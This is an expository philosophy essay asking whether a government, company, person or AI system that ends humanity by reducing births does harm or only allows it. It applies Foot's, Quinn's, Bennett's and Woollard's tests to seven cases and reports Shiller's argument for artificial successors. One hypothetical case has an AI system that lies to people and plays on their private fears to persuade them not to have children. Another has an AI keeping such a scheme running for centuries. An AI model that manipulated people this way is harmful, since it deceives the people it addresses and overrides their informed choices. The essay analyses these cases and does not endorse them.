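# Whether ending humanity by changing the incentives to have children counts as doing or allowing harm

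## The question and seven example cases

Most writing on human extinction deals with catastrophes such as asteroid strikes, pandemics and nuclear war. A species also dies out, more slowly, if its members have too few offspring to replace themselves, and in that case every individual might live a full life and die of old age. Such a decline raises a moral question when someone's conduct leads to it. Suppose a government, a company, a private person or an AI system changes the surroundings or incentives under which other people decide whether to have children. People respond by having fewer, the change lasts, and eventually nobody remains. Whoever makes that change is called the "shaper" below.

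Nobody in this case kills anyone, and the people who stay childless choose freely, so the usual marks of a grave wrong are missing. But the shaper set the conditions under which they chose, and humanity might have continued under different ones. It is therefore unclear whether the shaper destroyed humanity, let it end, or only gave people options that they happened to take.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a growing subculture, in and around the technology industry, of people who want artificial beings to succeed humanity. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humanity should engineer its own extinction once it can create artificial creatures with much better lives, and suggests that this could happen without force or suicide, through a "gradual petering out" of births. The physicist Max Tegmark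 similarly distinguishes gentle from hostile replacement. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) lists his scenarios, including "Descendants", in which AIs give humans "a graceful exit", and "Conquerors", in which AIs get rid of humans.

### Doing, allowing and enabling harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* calls a person "relevant" to an outcome if they could have prevented it. A relevant person does harm if they bring about a bad outcome, as when someone pushes a swimmer under water. They allow harm if they only fail to prevent it, as when someone on the bank leaves a drowning swimmer alone. A stranger on another continent who could not have helped the swimmer neither does the harm nor allows it.

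Enabling harm means removing something that would have stopped a harmful process. Suppose someone leaps from a burning building toward a net that a firefighter has set up, and an enemy pulls the net away. The enemy did not light the fire or push anyone, but it would be odd to say that the enemy merely failed to help. Philosophers disagree about how to classify such acts. Philippa Foot, whose papers of the 1970s and 1980s shaped much of the modern debate, counted enabling as allowing harm. Warren Quinn and Jonathan Bennett counted it as doing harm, and several later writers treat it as a third kind.

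The doctrine of doing and allowing is the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm, other things equal. Suppose a driver is rushing five people to hospital for an antivenom they need to survive. The driver may leave a sixth person to die at the roadside if the five would die because of the stop. Most people would say that the driver may not run over a healthy person who is blocking the road, even though in both cases one person dies and five are saved.

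Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, reject the doctrine, and in 1975 James Rachels offered a pair of cases meant to undermine it. Smith drowns a young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels thought that Jones had behaved no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. One of several replies comes from Shelly Kagan, who also rejects the doctrine. He pointed out that a factor can matter in some settings and not in others, so one matched pair settles little.

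Quinn's reply bears more directly on shapers. Quinn takes the doctrine to be about how much justification an act needs, and two acts with no justification, like Smith's and Jones's, can be equally bad. Quinn compared a citizen's right that the police stay out of the house with the right that the neighbours stay out. The police can acquire a good reason to enter more easily than the neighbours can, but breaking in without one is at least as bad when the police do it. A shaper will usually claim a justification, for instance that artificial successors would live better lives. If the doctrine is correct, a reason good enough to justify allowing humanity to end could fall well short of justifying bringing that end about.

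### Four distinctions that are easy to confuse with it

People often confuse the difference between doing and allowing with other morally important differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies four of these and uses examples to show that each is distinct from the difference between doing and allowing.

Whether someone intended an outcome or merely foresaw it is a separate question from whether they did harm or allowed it. A driver who hits a pedestrian without noticing has killed that person unintentionally, and a relative who watches a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune has deliberately allowed a death. So a shaper may have ended humanity without wanting to, or may have wanted it to end and only allowed it.

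The distinction between doing and allowing harm also doesn't depend on how easy the harm was to avoid. Not killing is usually easier than rescuing, but throwing a life preserver takes almost no effort, while someone whose light car has lost its brakes may have to cling to a tree to keep the car from rolling into a pedestrian.

Doing harm is also easily confused with making it certain. This matters here because no tax or payment guarantees that people will stop having children. Someone can do harm by making it more likely. For example, a poisoner who adds small doses to someone's meals, leaving a 20% chance of survival, has killed the victim if the victim dies. Someone can also merely allow a harm that is certain to follow, as when the only person able to water a plant doesn't water it.

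The last confusion is between doing harm and acting wrongly. Killing in self-defence is doing harm, but many people think it permissible. Parents who do not feed their children allow harm, and hardly anything is worse. If "doing" simply meant the wrong kind of involvement, the doctrine would be true by definition and would tell us nothing. But Fiery Cushman and colleagues reported in 2008 that their subjects' moral judgments of behaviour affected whether they classed it as doing or allowing. First reactions to the cases below therefore call for some caution, since a reader appalled by one of them may call it doing harm for that reason.

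### The seven cases

In each case, suppose that births drop well below the level needed to replace the population and stay there until nobody remains.

- *The sterilant.* A covert agent releases a substance that makes people infertile and has no other effect on their health. They go on trying to have children and never learn why they cannot.
- *The penalty.* A government taxes parents so heavily that most people who would like a child decide against it. The tax is public, and anyone prepared to pay it may have as many children as they want.
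- *The payment.* A rich company offers every adult a comfortable income for life on condition that they stay childless. People who turn the offer down keep everything they had before.
- *The withdrawal.* A provider ends the childcare and fertility treatment on which most parents have come to rely. Nobody forbids them to have children without this help, but few manage it.
- *The substitute.* Developers release AI companions and entertainment that most people come to find more attractive than family life. Children cost no more than they did before, and fewer people want them.
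- *The argument.* An AI system persuades people that having children is wrong. In the honest version it relies on accurate facts and on reasons that people can check, and in the manipulative version it lies and plays on each listener's private fears.
- *The bystander.* Births fall for reasons unrelated to anything that a particular AI system has done. The system could help people to have the children they want, and it does nothing.

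The sterilant and the bystander serve mainly as reference points for the other cases. Infertile people have no choice to make about conceiving, so most readers will readily class the sterilant as doing harm. The bystander has not shaped anything and can be relevant to the outcome only by not preventing it. The remaining five cases are harder because each involves both an act by the shaper and a decision by somebody else. A free and informed decision that comes between the shaper's act and the outcome is an "intervening choice". The honest argument leaves people well placed to make one, while the manipulative argument damages the information they use to decide.

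The descriptions don't specify the shaper's motives. The company behind the payment might want humanity gone, or it might be trying to relieve pressure on land and energy without considering the year 3000. The developers of the substitute might only want subscribers. Intention is a separate matter from doing and allowing, so a wicked motive does not by itself turn a case of allowing into one of doing, though it may well change how much blame the shaper deserves.

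All the definitions above also presuppose a harm that is done, allowed or enabled. There is obviously a harm when a swimmer drowns, but this is much less obvious when a child is never conceived.

### How long such an ending would take

The sterilant brings the quickest ending of this kind if it works on everyone at once. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, model a scenario in which births worldwide stop in 2024. They repeatedly apply the survival rate of each five-year age group from 2019 to 2024. The population falls from 8.1 billion to 4.5 billion by 2064 and to about 480 million by 2104, and the last person dies by 2134. That date depends on their assumption that nobody lives past 110. The longest well-documented human life lasted 122 years, so a reasonable outer limit for the time to extinction is about 120 years. Swanson and Tayman think humanity could effectively be gone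 much earlier, by 2089, when everyone alive would be 65 or older, with nobody younger to care for them.

The other cases are more likely to reduce births than to stop them. Suppose that women have one child each on average. About half of those children are girls, so each generation is about half the size of the one before. Starting from eight billion, the number of people after *n* generations is roughly

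8,000,000,000 × (1/2)ⁿ

which comes to about 7.8 million after ten generations and 7,600 after twenty. It drops below one after 33, since two multiplied by itself 33 times is about 8.6 billion. At thirty years to a generation, that is close to a thousand years. The sum is crude. It treats everyone now alive as a single generation, and it ignores the bad luck that would probably finish off a population of a few dozen before the formula does. Neither simplification changes the scale much.

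The pace depends heavily on how far births fall and whether they keep falling. Swanson and Tayman also projected what would happen if the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44 kept dropping by 7.5% every five years, as it did between 2019 and 2024. Humanity would die out by 2394, much sooner than under a steady one-child average, because by 2109 the ratio would fall to the equivalent of roughly 0.6 children per woman. This is better read as an illustration than a forecast, since it extends a five-year trend over nearly four centuries.

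A mild shortfall in births would take far longer to end humanity. Swanson and Tayman collected estimates of current world fertility that range from 2.2 to 2.29 children per woman, close to the replacement level of a little over two. The United Nations' central projection for 2100 is about 1.84. If fertility stayed at that level, each generation would be about 12% smaller than the last, and a population of ten billion would take about 170 generations, or five thousand years, to disappear. If a bystander did nothing in 2100, someone else would still have thousands of years to step in.

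The shaper may therefore act centuries before humanity ends. Suppose the payment begins in 2030 and holds births at one per woman. The last person would die some time after the year 3000, and about thirty generations would have had the chance to raise births again, though the later ones would have had few people left to do so. Any human who designed the scheme would be long dead, but an AI system might still be running it. The sterilant might need to be released only once, whereas the company or its successors would have to keep funding the payment and offering it to each new generation. Most of the people who accepted it would have grown up with the offer already in place.

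## Who is harmed when people stop having children

A child who is never conceived does not seem to lose anything, because there is no child. This missing-victim problem comes before any question about doing and allowing, because if the company behind the payment harms nobody, it hardly matters whether its conduct is more like doing harm or allowing it.

When people stop having children, any loss might fall on the people who would have been born, on living people who wanted children or grandchildren, or on people who wanted humanity to continue. The world might also be worse without humanity even if nobody is worse off.

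### People who would have been born

Jan Narveson, in *Population and Having Children Now*, argues that possible people cannot lose anything. He says parents don't confer life on someone, because before conception there is nobody to receive it, and anyone who exists already has it. He judges harm and benefit by comparing how a person is at one time with how the same person was earlier. This comparison can't be made for someone who did not exist earlier, so he concludes that nobody owes possible people anything.

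This argument may lead to an implausible conclusion. If a good life cannot benefit the person who comes to have it, a life of unrelieved misery should not harm that person either. Narveson mostly accepts this and objects to such births chiefly when they burden other people, though he makes an exception when a baby can be expected to have a horrible disease that will soon kill it. Most people think the child's own misery would be reason enough not to conceive it.

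Derek Parfit suggested a way to count possible people by distinguishing an outcome that is *worse* for someone from one that is *less good* for them. Never existing isn't worse for a person, since it leaves nobody badly off. But a good life is good for whoever lives it, and an outcome without that person is less good for them because it contains nothing that is good for them. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, build on this distinction to argue that we can wrong people by failing to give them a good life. They add that possible people's claims differ in kind from those of existing people, who may take priority. Some such limit seems necessary, because almost any act changes who meets whom and when, and so prevents somebody from being conceived. If each of those possible people had a full-strength objection, hardly anything would be permissible.

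Jonathan Glover's infertility pill is the thought experiment closest to the payment. The pill makes everyone alive better off but leaves them all unable to have children. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, assigns levels of well-being to the outcomes. If everyone takes the pill, each living person has a well-being of 10 and nobody else is ever born. If many refuse, each living person has 8, and a great many future people have 10. If we can add these numbers together, as a utilitarian would, the pill makes things worse when the future people would number more than a fifth of those now alive. Roberts finds it hard to imagine that people would really be better off with no babies of their own or anyone else's, and one could say the same about an income for life.

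The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that taking the pill would make things worse. Since the pill improves life for everyone who exists, he reasons that it must be worse because of the people who will never exist, and that those people must matter for their own sakes. Roberts agrees that they matter, but does not think this means all their losses do. On her view, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. A miserable child's suffering therefore counts, but the happiness a child misses by never being conceived does not. This view fits ordinary opinion about miserable lives better than Narveson's argument does, but it still implies that the payment harms none of the people who are never born.

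It also has an awkward consequence. McMahan imagines that we could settle a distant planet with a huge number of people, most of whom would have good lives and some terrible ones. If the terrible lives count against settling it and the good ones don't count in favour, it seems we ought to leave the planet empty. Roberts replies that settling it is permissible because each possible settler has a very good chance of a life worth living. But she accepts that a world in which some settlers are miserable is worse than one in which nobody settled the planet. The same ranking seems to apply to the Earth, where some future people will certainly have terrible lives. A shaper could then claim that ending births had improved the world, which is a much stronger claim than Roberts's neutrality about happy lives first seemed to support.

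McMahan recognises that counting the unborn as full victims also causes problems. If there is only a weak reason to create people with good lives, the reason to avoid extinction may be weaker than many of us believe. If the reason is strong, people have a duty to have children much more often than most of us would accept. In the payment case, a strong reason would mean that the company acted wrongly, but so did everyone who took the money.

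### People who are alive, or will be

Harm to living people is easier to identify. Narveson, who thinks we owe possible people nothing, says that a child with good prospects directly benefits its parents and others who wish the family well, and usually strangers too, since people produce more than they consume. Someone made infertile by the sterilant has plainly lost something. It is less clear that the payment harms those who accept it, because they get what they chose. A woman whose son accepts the payment loses the grandchildren she hoped for, and her disappointment is real, but she was never entitled to grandchildren from him.

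Other losses come later. If Narveson is right that more people make everyone richer, a long decline should make the remaining people poorer. Swanson and Tayman's projection suggests that, near the end, old people would have nobody younger to look after them. These people will exist, so neither Narveson nor Roberts has grounds for ignoring their losses.

Showing that the payment harms them is hard, however, because it changes which people have children and when. After a few generations, probably no one alive would have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the payment hasn't made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Critics can still object that the company brought lonely and neglected people into being, or that someone should have cared for them, but they can't make the simplest complaint, that the scheme made these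 people's lives go worse. People already alive when the scheme began can still make that complaint.

Some people also want humanity to continue for reasons unconnected with their own families. Someone who plants a slow-growing forest or spends forty years on a dictionary may expect later generations to use it, and might reasonably feel that the work had lost much of its point if there were none. This loss to an existing person is probably modest in the early decades of the payment, when humanity still has a thousand years left, and much greater for people who can see the end coming. The loss also depends on how other people use their own freedom, so it seems a weak basis for saying that they, or whoever paid them, did anything wrong.

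### Equivalence views and further-loss views

Philosophers disagree about whether these losses to actual people are the only thing that makes extinction bad. On an *equivalence view*, human extinction is bad only because of what happens to people while it comes about, such as suffering, early death or frustrated wishes. On a *further-loss view*, the absence of humanity is an additional loss, however gently it came about. Some writers think extinction would be an improvement, including David Benatar, who argues that it is always better never to come into existence.

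Narveson's position is an equivalence view. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar one from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A principle can be rejected only for some individual's own reasons, so it isn't enough that the universe would contain less value. As Beard and Kaczmarek set out her argument, we wrong people when we fail to take their interests into account, and we take account of those interests by looking at the burdens a principle would impose. If a principle permits us not to create a certain person, and we don't, that person never exists and so bears no burden. Only people who did, do or will exist can therefore object to a principle. They could still object to pain, early death or psychological trauma on the way to extinction, and Finneron-Burns thinks extinction would be wrong if it involved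 these.

Beard and Kaczmarek reply that this assumes what it needs to prove. Interests include receiving benefits as well as avoiding burdens, and a contractualist could let people object to principles that deny them something good. This seems right, but it shows only that a contractualist *may* consider possible people's objections, and Beard and Kaczmarek acknowledge that their arguments would not force one to.

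An equivalence view implies that the company has neither done nor allowed anything bad if people accept its payment freely and the last generations live in comfort and don't despair. On this view, any complaint against the company must concern how it treats people who actually exist. It might lie to them, exploit their poverty or leave the last of them to die alone, but each of these would be just as bad if humanity survived. Leaving thirty frail people without help would be as bad for them in Lyon as in the last inhabited town on Earth.

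The Victorian utilitarian Sidgwick gave the classic statement of a further-loss view in *Methods of Ethics*, where he wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. He still thought that a person may choose celibacy for the sake of their own happiness, because everyone else's desire to have children is strong enough to keep up the population. He compared this to crossing a bridge: an army marching over it might break it, but nobody would say that one traveller's crossing tends to destroy it.

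That reasoning counts more strongly against the company than against the people who take its money. Each of them can say at first that plenty of others will go on having children, although this excuse weakens as more people accept. The company cannot say this if it makes the offer to everyone and expects nearly everyone to accept. It resembles the officer who orders the army across the bridge more than a traveller crossing it, and its offer works by outweighing the desire that Sidgwick relied on.

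But Sidgwick's verdict depends, he says, on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. If artificial successors were happier than people, a utilitarian might have to withdraw the charge. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* helps to show why further-loss views divide here. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time, so deaths alone can't explain what would be special about extinction. The difference seems to be that if humanity survives, others will live on after them. Some philosophers care about this because of the number of flourishing lives that could still follow. If that is all they care about, they should have no objection to successors whose lives go at least as well and are at least as numerous. Others think that humanity itself is valuable and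 that we ought to conserve it, so they would still regard the payment as a disaster, whatever came afterwards.

### Shiller's argument from changing identities

Shiller's case for artificial successors challenges the distinction between doing and allowing. It begins with a principle many people accept, that we should not improve our own lives when this lowers the quality of life of future generations by far more, even if our choice changes who will be born. For example, burning fuel without regard to the climate is wrong even though the people who suffer from it would not otherwise have existed. Shiller then proposes a companion principle that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who they are. If artificial creatures would have much better lives than our descendants, the companion principle favours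 creating them instead.

Shiller finds no basis for the reply that the first principle is stricter because it forbids harm while the second demands benefits. The difference can't be that the first is about lowering well-being and the second about raising it, because raising and lowering require somebody whose well-being changes. When every option produces different people, no individual's well-being goes up or down, and we can only compare a population with better lives to one with worse lives. A duty not to choose the worse population is then also a duty to choose the better one.

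Shiller also considers drawing the line between doing and allowing harm. Refusing to make sacrifices for the future looks like allowing worse lives, while enriching ourselves at its expense looks like producing them. He sets this distinction aside, calling it highly suspect. He also suggests that it gets its appeal from the difference between intending an outcome and foreseeing it, which his principles don't address. This part of his argument is weak. The driver with the antivenom doesn't aim at anybody's death in either version of that example, yet most people judge the two versions differently, so a difference in intention can't explain their reaction.

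He also argues on practical grounds that most large policies will have both good and bad effects in the distant future, so if the good effects could never make up for the bad ones, we could hardly adopt any policy. This is a sound objection to giving future benefits no weight, but the doctrine of doing and allowing says only that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Someone who accepts the doctrine can still give future benefits a great deal of weight.

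The argument from identity is by far the strongest of these. It undermines the comparison between harming people and failing to benefit them, because that comparison needs an identifiable person who could have been better or worse off. Whether an agent caused something or only allowed it is a separate question. Suppose one company buries poison that will leak into a valley in three hundred years, and another discovers natural arsenic that will reach a second valley at the same time and leaves it there. Suppose also that each decision affects who will live in the valley. The first company still poisoned a valley, and the second still failed to prevent a poisoning.

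In a note, Shiller considers the idea that we must not push the future below the course it was already on, though we needn't push it above that course. He replies that there may be no such course when the future depends so heavily on exactly what we do. Applied here, this is a fair point about humanity as a whole, since whether humanity has descendants is just a matter of what people decide to do, but it has less force against a single shaper. Tiny details of what the company does now may affect who is alive in 2500 without affecting whether anyone is. If people were having enough children before the offer and would have gone on doing so, we know roughly what the company diverted them from.

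### Asking about the outcome instead of the victim

This suggests a way round the problem of the missing victim, which is to ask whether the shaper brought about human extinction or merely permitted it, and to leave open for now whether extinction harms anyone. People draw this distinction easily even where there is no victim. Suppose a farmer sprays the last orchids of some species with a chemical that leaves them healthy but unable to set seed. On another farm, a disease has had the same effect on the last orchids of a different species, and the owner has a remedy but doesn't use it. No plant dies early in either case, and no unborn orchid is wronged. Yet the first farmer has wiped out a species, while the second has let one die out. The difference between them is much the same as the difference between the sterilant and the bystander.

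The drawback is that we can no longer infer from the classification how much it matters. Warren Quinn and Fiona Woollard, for example, defend the doctrine by appeal to a victim's rights over their own body and whatever else belongs to them. A person who is never conceived has no body or belongings, so these defences apply only to people who exist. Even if the company brought about extinction as surely as the farmer did, a follower of Quinn could object to what it did to people along the way, but could not appeal to the rights of people who were never conceived to argue that bringing about extinction was worse than allowing it.

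A further-loss view doesn't automatically give us a reason to think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A utilitarian may agree with Sidgwick about how great a crime it would be to end humanity and still reject that distinction. An AI system that could easily have helped people to have children, and did nothing, may then be as much at fault as the company. The idea that humanity is worth conserving looks more promising. Someone who values an old church will usually think it worse to demolish it than to refuse money for the roof, even if it ends up as rubble either way. Perhaps the same is true of humanity. If so, the explanation must be what we owe to valuable things, since it can't be the rights of people who never existed.

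## What the main tests of doing and allowing say

The farmer who sprayed the orchids clearly did harm, and the farmer who kept back the remedy clearly allowed it. The payment and the substitute are harder to classify, and defining doing harm as "bringing it about" doesn't help much. Philosophers have proposed several tests that are more precise. Five of them give usable answers about the sterilant, the payment, the substitute and the bystander, if we treat human extinction as the outcome and set aside for now the free choices other people make between the company's offer and the missing births.

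### Taking the shaper out of the story

The simplest test is whether the outcome would have happened without the agent. Someone who pushes a swimmer under water does harm, because the swimmer would have lived if that person had never existed. If the swimmer was already in trouble, an onlooker who doesn't help only allows the harm, since the swimmer would have drowned anyway. By this test, the sterilant, the payment and the substitute are cases of doing, because births would have continued without them. The bystander is a case of allowing, because births would have fallen whether or not the AI system existed.

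Shelly Kagan found a counterexample to this test. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The brother refuses and the younger man starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger one would have inherited the throne and eaten well. By this test, then, the new king killed him, when he plainly only let him die. The test could misclassify the bystander in the same way. Suppose the money that paid for the AI system would otherwise have gone to a programme that kept births up. Humanity would then have survived if nobody had built the system, so its inactivity would count as doing harm.

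The philosopher Alan Donagan proposed a version that avoids this. He kept the agent in the story but imagined their power to act suspended, as if by sleep or a trance, and asked whether the outcome would still have followed. A sleeping king would not have fed his brother either, so the new king counts as allowing the death, and so does an AI system that somebody switches off for the relevant century. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jonathan Bennett found a problem with this version too. In his example, Henry has a muscular spasm that will jerk his hand onto an alarm button unless he fights it. He fights it, and the alarm stays silent. The alarm would have sounded if his agency had been suspended, so on Donagan's test Henry keeps it silent, although most of us would say he just refrains from setting it off.

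Kagan also considered asking only whether the outcome would have happened if the agent had reacted differently. This test removes the distinction between doing and allowing, because a bystander who could have rescued a drowning swimmer but didn't would count as doing harm.

Some people think the absent-agent test shows why allowing harm is less serious. They reason that an agent contributes nothing to harm that would have happened without them. Bennett called this a muddle. An AI system that could have kept humanity going and didn't has made a choice about it, unlike a system that never existed.

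### Foot's sequences

Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how the agent is related to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. On her account, an agent does harm by *initiating* the sequence or by *sustaining* it when it would otherwise have stopped. Removing an obstacle to the sequence (*enabling* it) and leaving it to run (*forbearing to prevent* it) both count as allowing harm.

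The covert agent starts a sequence of events by releasing the sterilant. The company starts one with its offer and also sustains it, because it has to fund the payment for each new generation. The developers of the substitute also start one if people's interest in family life was steady before the substitute was released. The bystander refrains from preventing a decline that began elsewhere.

These answers depend on where we think the sequence begins. People have always grown old and died, and humanity has lasted only because births make up for the deaths. We could therefore describe the sequence leading to extinction as running all along, with births as the obstacle to it. On that description, anyone who reduces births only removes an obstacle, so even the covert agent merely allowed humanity to end, and the farmer with the spray merely allowed the orchids to die out. Those conclusions are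 hard to accept, so something must be wrong with the description.

Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, suggests that Foot's test depends on whether the harmful sequence is "appropriately independent" of the agent, and that when it started is not decisive. In Warren Quinn's example, a man who usually lights his elderly neighbour's furnace rushes off one day to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The neighbour wasn't in danger beforehand, yet the man allows the death and doesn't cause it as a killer would. Woollard adds that an agent who removes a barrier belonging to the victim should count as sustaining the harmful sequence, and so as doing harm. People's fertility belongs to them if anything does, so the sterilant is a case of doing on either description. The payment is less clear, since it leaves people's fertility intact and pays them enough not to use it.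 Woollard accepts that Foot never explained what makes a sequence independent enough, and regards the account as promising but incomplete.

### Bennett's test, applied to the payment

Bennett's test, as Sepielli explains it in *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality*, considers all the ways the agent could have moved her body. She did the harm if few of those movements would have led to the victim being harmed when and how he was, and she allowed it if most of them would have. Someone who pours salt on a slug has killed it, because almost any other movement would have left it alive. Someone who fails to lift a slug out of the path of a car has let it die, because almost any other movement would also have left it there. Bennett preferred to speak of "positive" and "negative" relevance to an outcome, and didn't claim that these terms exactly match everyday talk of doing and allowing.

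A company has no body to move, but at any given time its board could use its money and staff in many ways. Suppose the outcome is that births fall to about one per woman and stay there until humanity dies out, roughly a thousand years later. The board could have paid a dividend, built a railway, bought a shipping line, endowed an observatory or left the money in the bank. Each of these covers a huge number of slightly different decisions, and all of them leave births more or less as they were. The outcome follows only if the income is large enough to tempt most people, depends on their staying childless, is open to nearly everyone and remains on offer for centuries. If the company restricts the offer to one country, or drops the condition, humanity most likely survives. Since very few of the board's options lead to extinction, the company's relevance to it is positive.

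Bennett also stated the test in terms of explanation, with the same result. He looked for the least informative fact about an agent's behaviour that is enough to complete a causal explanation of the outcome. If somebody jogs past while you drown, it is enough to know that the jogger didn't pull you out. In the bystander case, it is enough to know that the AI system didn't help. But to explain the fall in births, we have to mention the company's offer, which is a positive fact.

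The test gives the same result for the sterilant and the substitute, because most substances the covert agent could have released would not have made anyone infertile, and most products the developers could have sold would not have displaced family life.

The answer for the payment can change later. Suppose the company sets up a fund in 2030 that pays out automatically. By 2130 the directors could do almost anything and the payments would continue, so their relevance is negative, while the relevance of the people who set up the fund remains positive. If the directors had to vote the money through every year, their relevance would be positive too. It would be strange if this detail of company procedure made a great moral difference, and Bennett didn't think it did. He held that the number of other ways of behaving that would have had the same result can't matter in itself. He suggested that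 we tend to think doing harm is worse because a harm that follows from only a few of our options is usually easy to avoid. The board could have avoided ending humanity by doing nearly anything else with its money, and Bennett could condemn it on that ground without relying on the doctrine of doing and allowing.

One of the two standard objections to Bennett's test is Quinn's, which uses two cases about staying still. In the first, dust will settle on a tiny electrical circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, unless Henry moves. Any movement will save Bill, so if Henry stays still, the test makes him positively relevant to the death. In the second, a motion detector will set off the explosion if Henry moves at all. If he waves an arm and kills Bill, the test makes him only negatively relevant, because almost every movement would have had the same effect. Both answers look backwards.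 Bennett replied that we are so used to stillness being harmless that we misjudge the rare cases where it isn't. He imagined someone who finds himself sitting on a patient's chest and stays there until she suffocates, which does look like killing. That reply explains why Henry's staying still might be a kind of doing, but it does little to make waving an arm look like allowing.

Frances Howard-Snyder's objection is more damaging. An assassin named Sassan shoots Victor. If Sassan had hesitated, a second assassin, Baxter, would have shot Victor himself. Sassan could have turned his gun on Baxter, but nearly everything else he could have done would also have left Victor dead. On Bennett's test, Sassan is therefore only negatively relevant to the death, although he obviously killed Victor. Bennett replied that the outcome to explain is Victor's death at that particular moment. Howard-Snyder answered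 that the case can be changed so that Baxter's bullet would have arrived at exactly the same moment. The same problem would arise for the payment if a rival company had an identical offer ready to launch the same morning.

### Quinn's most direct contribution

On Quinn's test, an agent does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is a failure to act. In Woollard's example, a rescue worker driving two injured men to hospital passes a third in the path of a rolling boulder. Driving is an action, but it helps to explain the third man's death only because it explains why the worker didn't free him. The worker's most direct contribution is therefore the failure to free him, which makes this a case of allowing. An AI system that runs a power grid while births fall is in much the same position, so it too allows the harm. The company contributes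 most directly to the fall in births by offering and paying the money, and the developers by releasing their product. These are actions, as is releasing the sterilant, so all three are cases of doing.

Bennett complained that Quinn never explained what makes something an action. That leaves unclear whether an AI system acts when it considers a request for help with fertility treatment and turns it down. Woollard suggests fixing this by applying the absent-agent test to the description of the behaviour instead of the harm. If Sassan had never existed, it would be false that he pulled the trigger, so pulling it is an action. It would still be true that he didn't shoot Baxter, so that is an inaction. Likewise, the company's offer is an action because it would be false that the company made it if the company had never existed, but the AI system's giving no help is an inaction because that would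 still be true without the system. This also deals with the second assassin, because Baxter's presence makes no difference to whether Sassan pulled the trigger.

Quinn allowed one exception. A man is riding a train to save some drowning people, and somebody is tied to the track ahead. He could stop the train but lets it go on so that he can reach them. Quinn thought that the man kills the person on the track, because the train is serving his purpose. If he had left it running for some other reason, and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it, he would not have killed anyone. The automatic fund seems similar to this train. Directors who leave it running because they want people to stay childless would be doing harm, while directors who are merely too busy to wind it up would be allowing it. In this exception, unlike in Bennett's test, the answer depends on the directors' reasons.

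### Woollard's chain of substantial facts

Fiona Woollard's test develops Foot's idea of a sequence. An agent does harm if a complete chain of "substantial" facts leads from the agent's behaviour to an effect on something that belongs to the victim, such as the victim's body. In *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's book on this test, Blair (2015) explains "substantial" with examples about a car on a slope above a cliff.

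If someone pushes the car and it rolls over the cliff, killing the driver, the push and the rolling are positive facts, or facts about what is the case. They are therefore substantial, and the pusher does harm. If the car is already rolling and someone doesn't put a rock in its way, the fact linking that person to the death is that no rock was there. Negative facts like this are normally only conditions for the sequence and not part of it, so the person allows harm. Someone who removes a rock from the car's path also allows harm, unless the rock belongs to the driver, who put it there for protection, in which case removing it counts as doing harm.

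A negative fact can also be substantial if it goes against our normal presuppositions. Suppose Smith sucks all the oxygen out of a room where Jones is sitting, and Jones dies. The lack of oxygen is a negative fact, but we normally presuppose that rooms contain oxygen, so Smith does harm.

Woollard's test classifies the sterilant case as doing harm and the bystander case as allowing it. It gives less definite results for the payment and substitute cases.

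| Test | Sterilant | Payment | Substitute | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent agent | Doing | Doing | Doing | Allowing |
| Foot | Doing: initiates | Doing: initiates and sustains | Doing: initiates | Allowing: forbears to prevent |
| Bennett | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Quinn | Doing | Doing | Doing | Allowing |
| Woollard | Doing: damages people's bodies | Unclear: damages nothing that anyone owns | Unclear, for the same reason | Allowing |

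The agreement in the first four rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests are related and each has known counterexamples. But the tests fail in different cases, and none of the counterexamples depends on a feature of the ordinary version of the payment.

### When the outcome is an absence

Woollard's test is harder to apply to a fall in births because no chain of events can run from the company to a child who is never conceived. When someone pushes a swimmer under, by contrast, the chain runs from the person's hand to the water in the swimmer's lungs.

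The problem also arises on a theory that Barry, Lindauer and Øverland draw on in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*. On that theory, doing harm requires both a relevant action and a complete causal process from the action to the harm. If there is an action but no complete process, the agent enables harm. In one of their examples, a man puts down a rock that stops someone from getting out of the way of a runaway cart. He acts, but the cart injures the victim, and he only blocks the escape. The payment seems to work similarly. Money goes into an account, and then a process that would have led to a child never starts. Someone who holds this theory might well say that the company enabled extinction rather than doing it.

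The sterilant avoids the difficulty because it has a more immediate victim. The substance enters and damages a living person's body, and every step up to that point is an event. That person is injured even if we don't count the children who are never conceived, and the covert agent has injured billions of others in the same way. We can argue about whether the further step from mass infertility to extinction passes through an absence, but the answer hardly affects the charge of doing harm.

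The payment causes no such injury. People who accept it have more money than before and can still conceive if they give up the income. Woollard's test requires an effect on something that belongs to somebody. Neither unconceived children nor disappointed grandparents have lost anything that was theirs, and it isn't obvious that anybody owns the future of humanity. The company may therefore have done no harm *to* anyone by this route, even if it has brought about extinction.

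The company's act can bring something about even though it ends in an absence. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer points out that in many guns, pulling the trigger removes something that holds the firing mechanism back. Someone stabbed through the heart dies because blood no longer reaches the brain. If an absence anywhere in the causal chain were enough to turn doing into allowing, some of the clearest murders would be cases of letting die.

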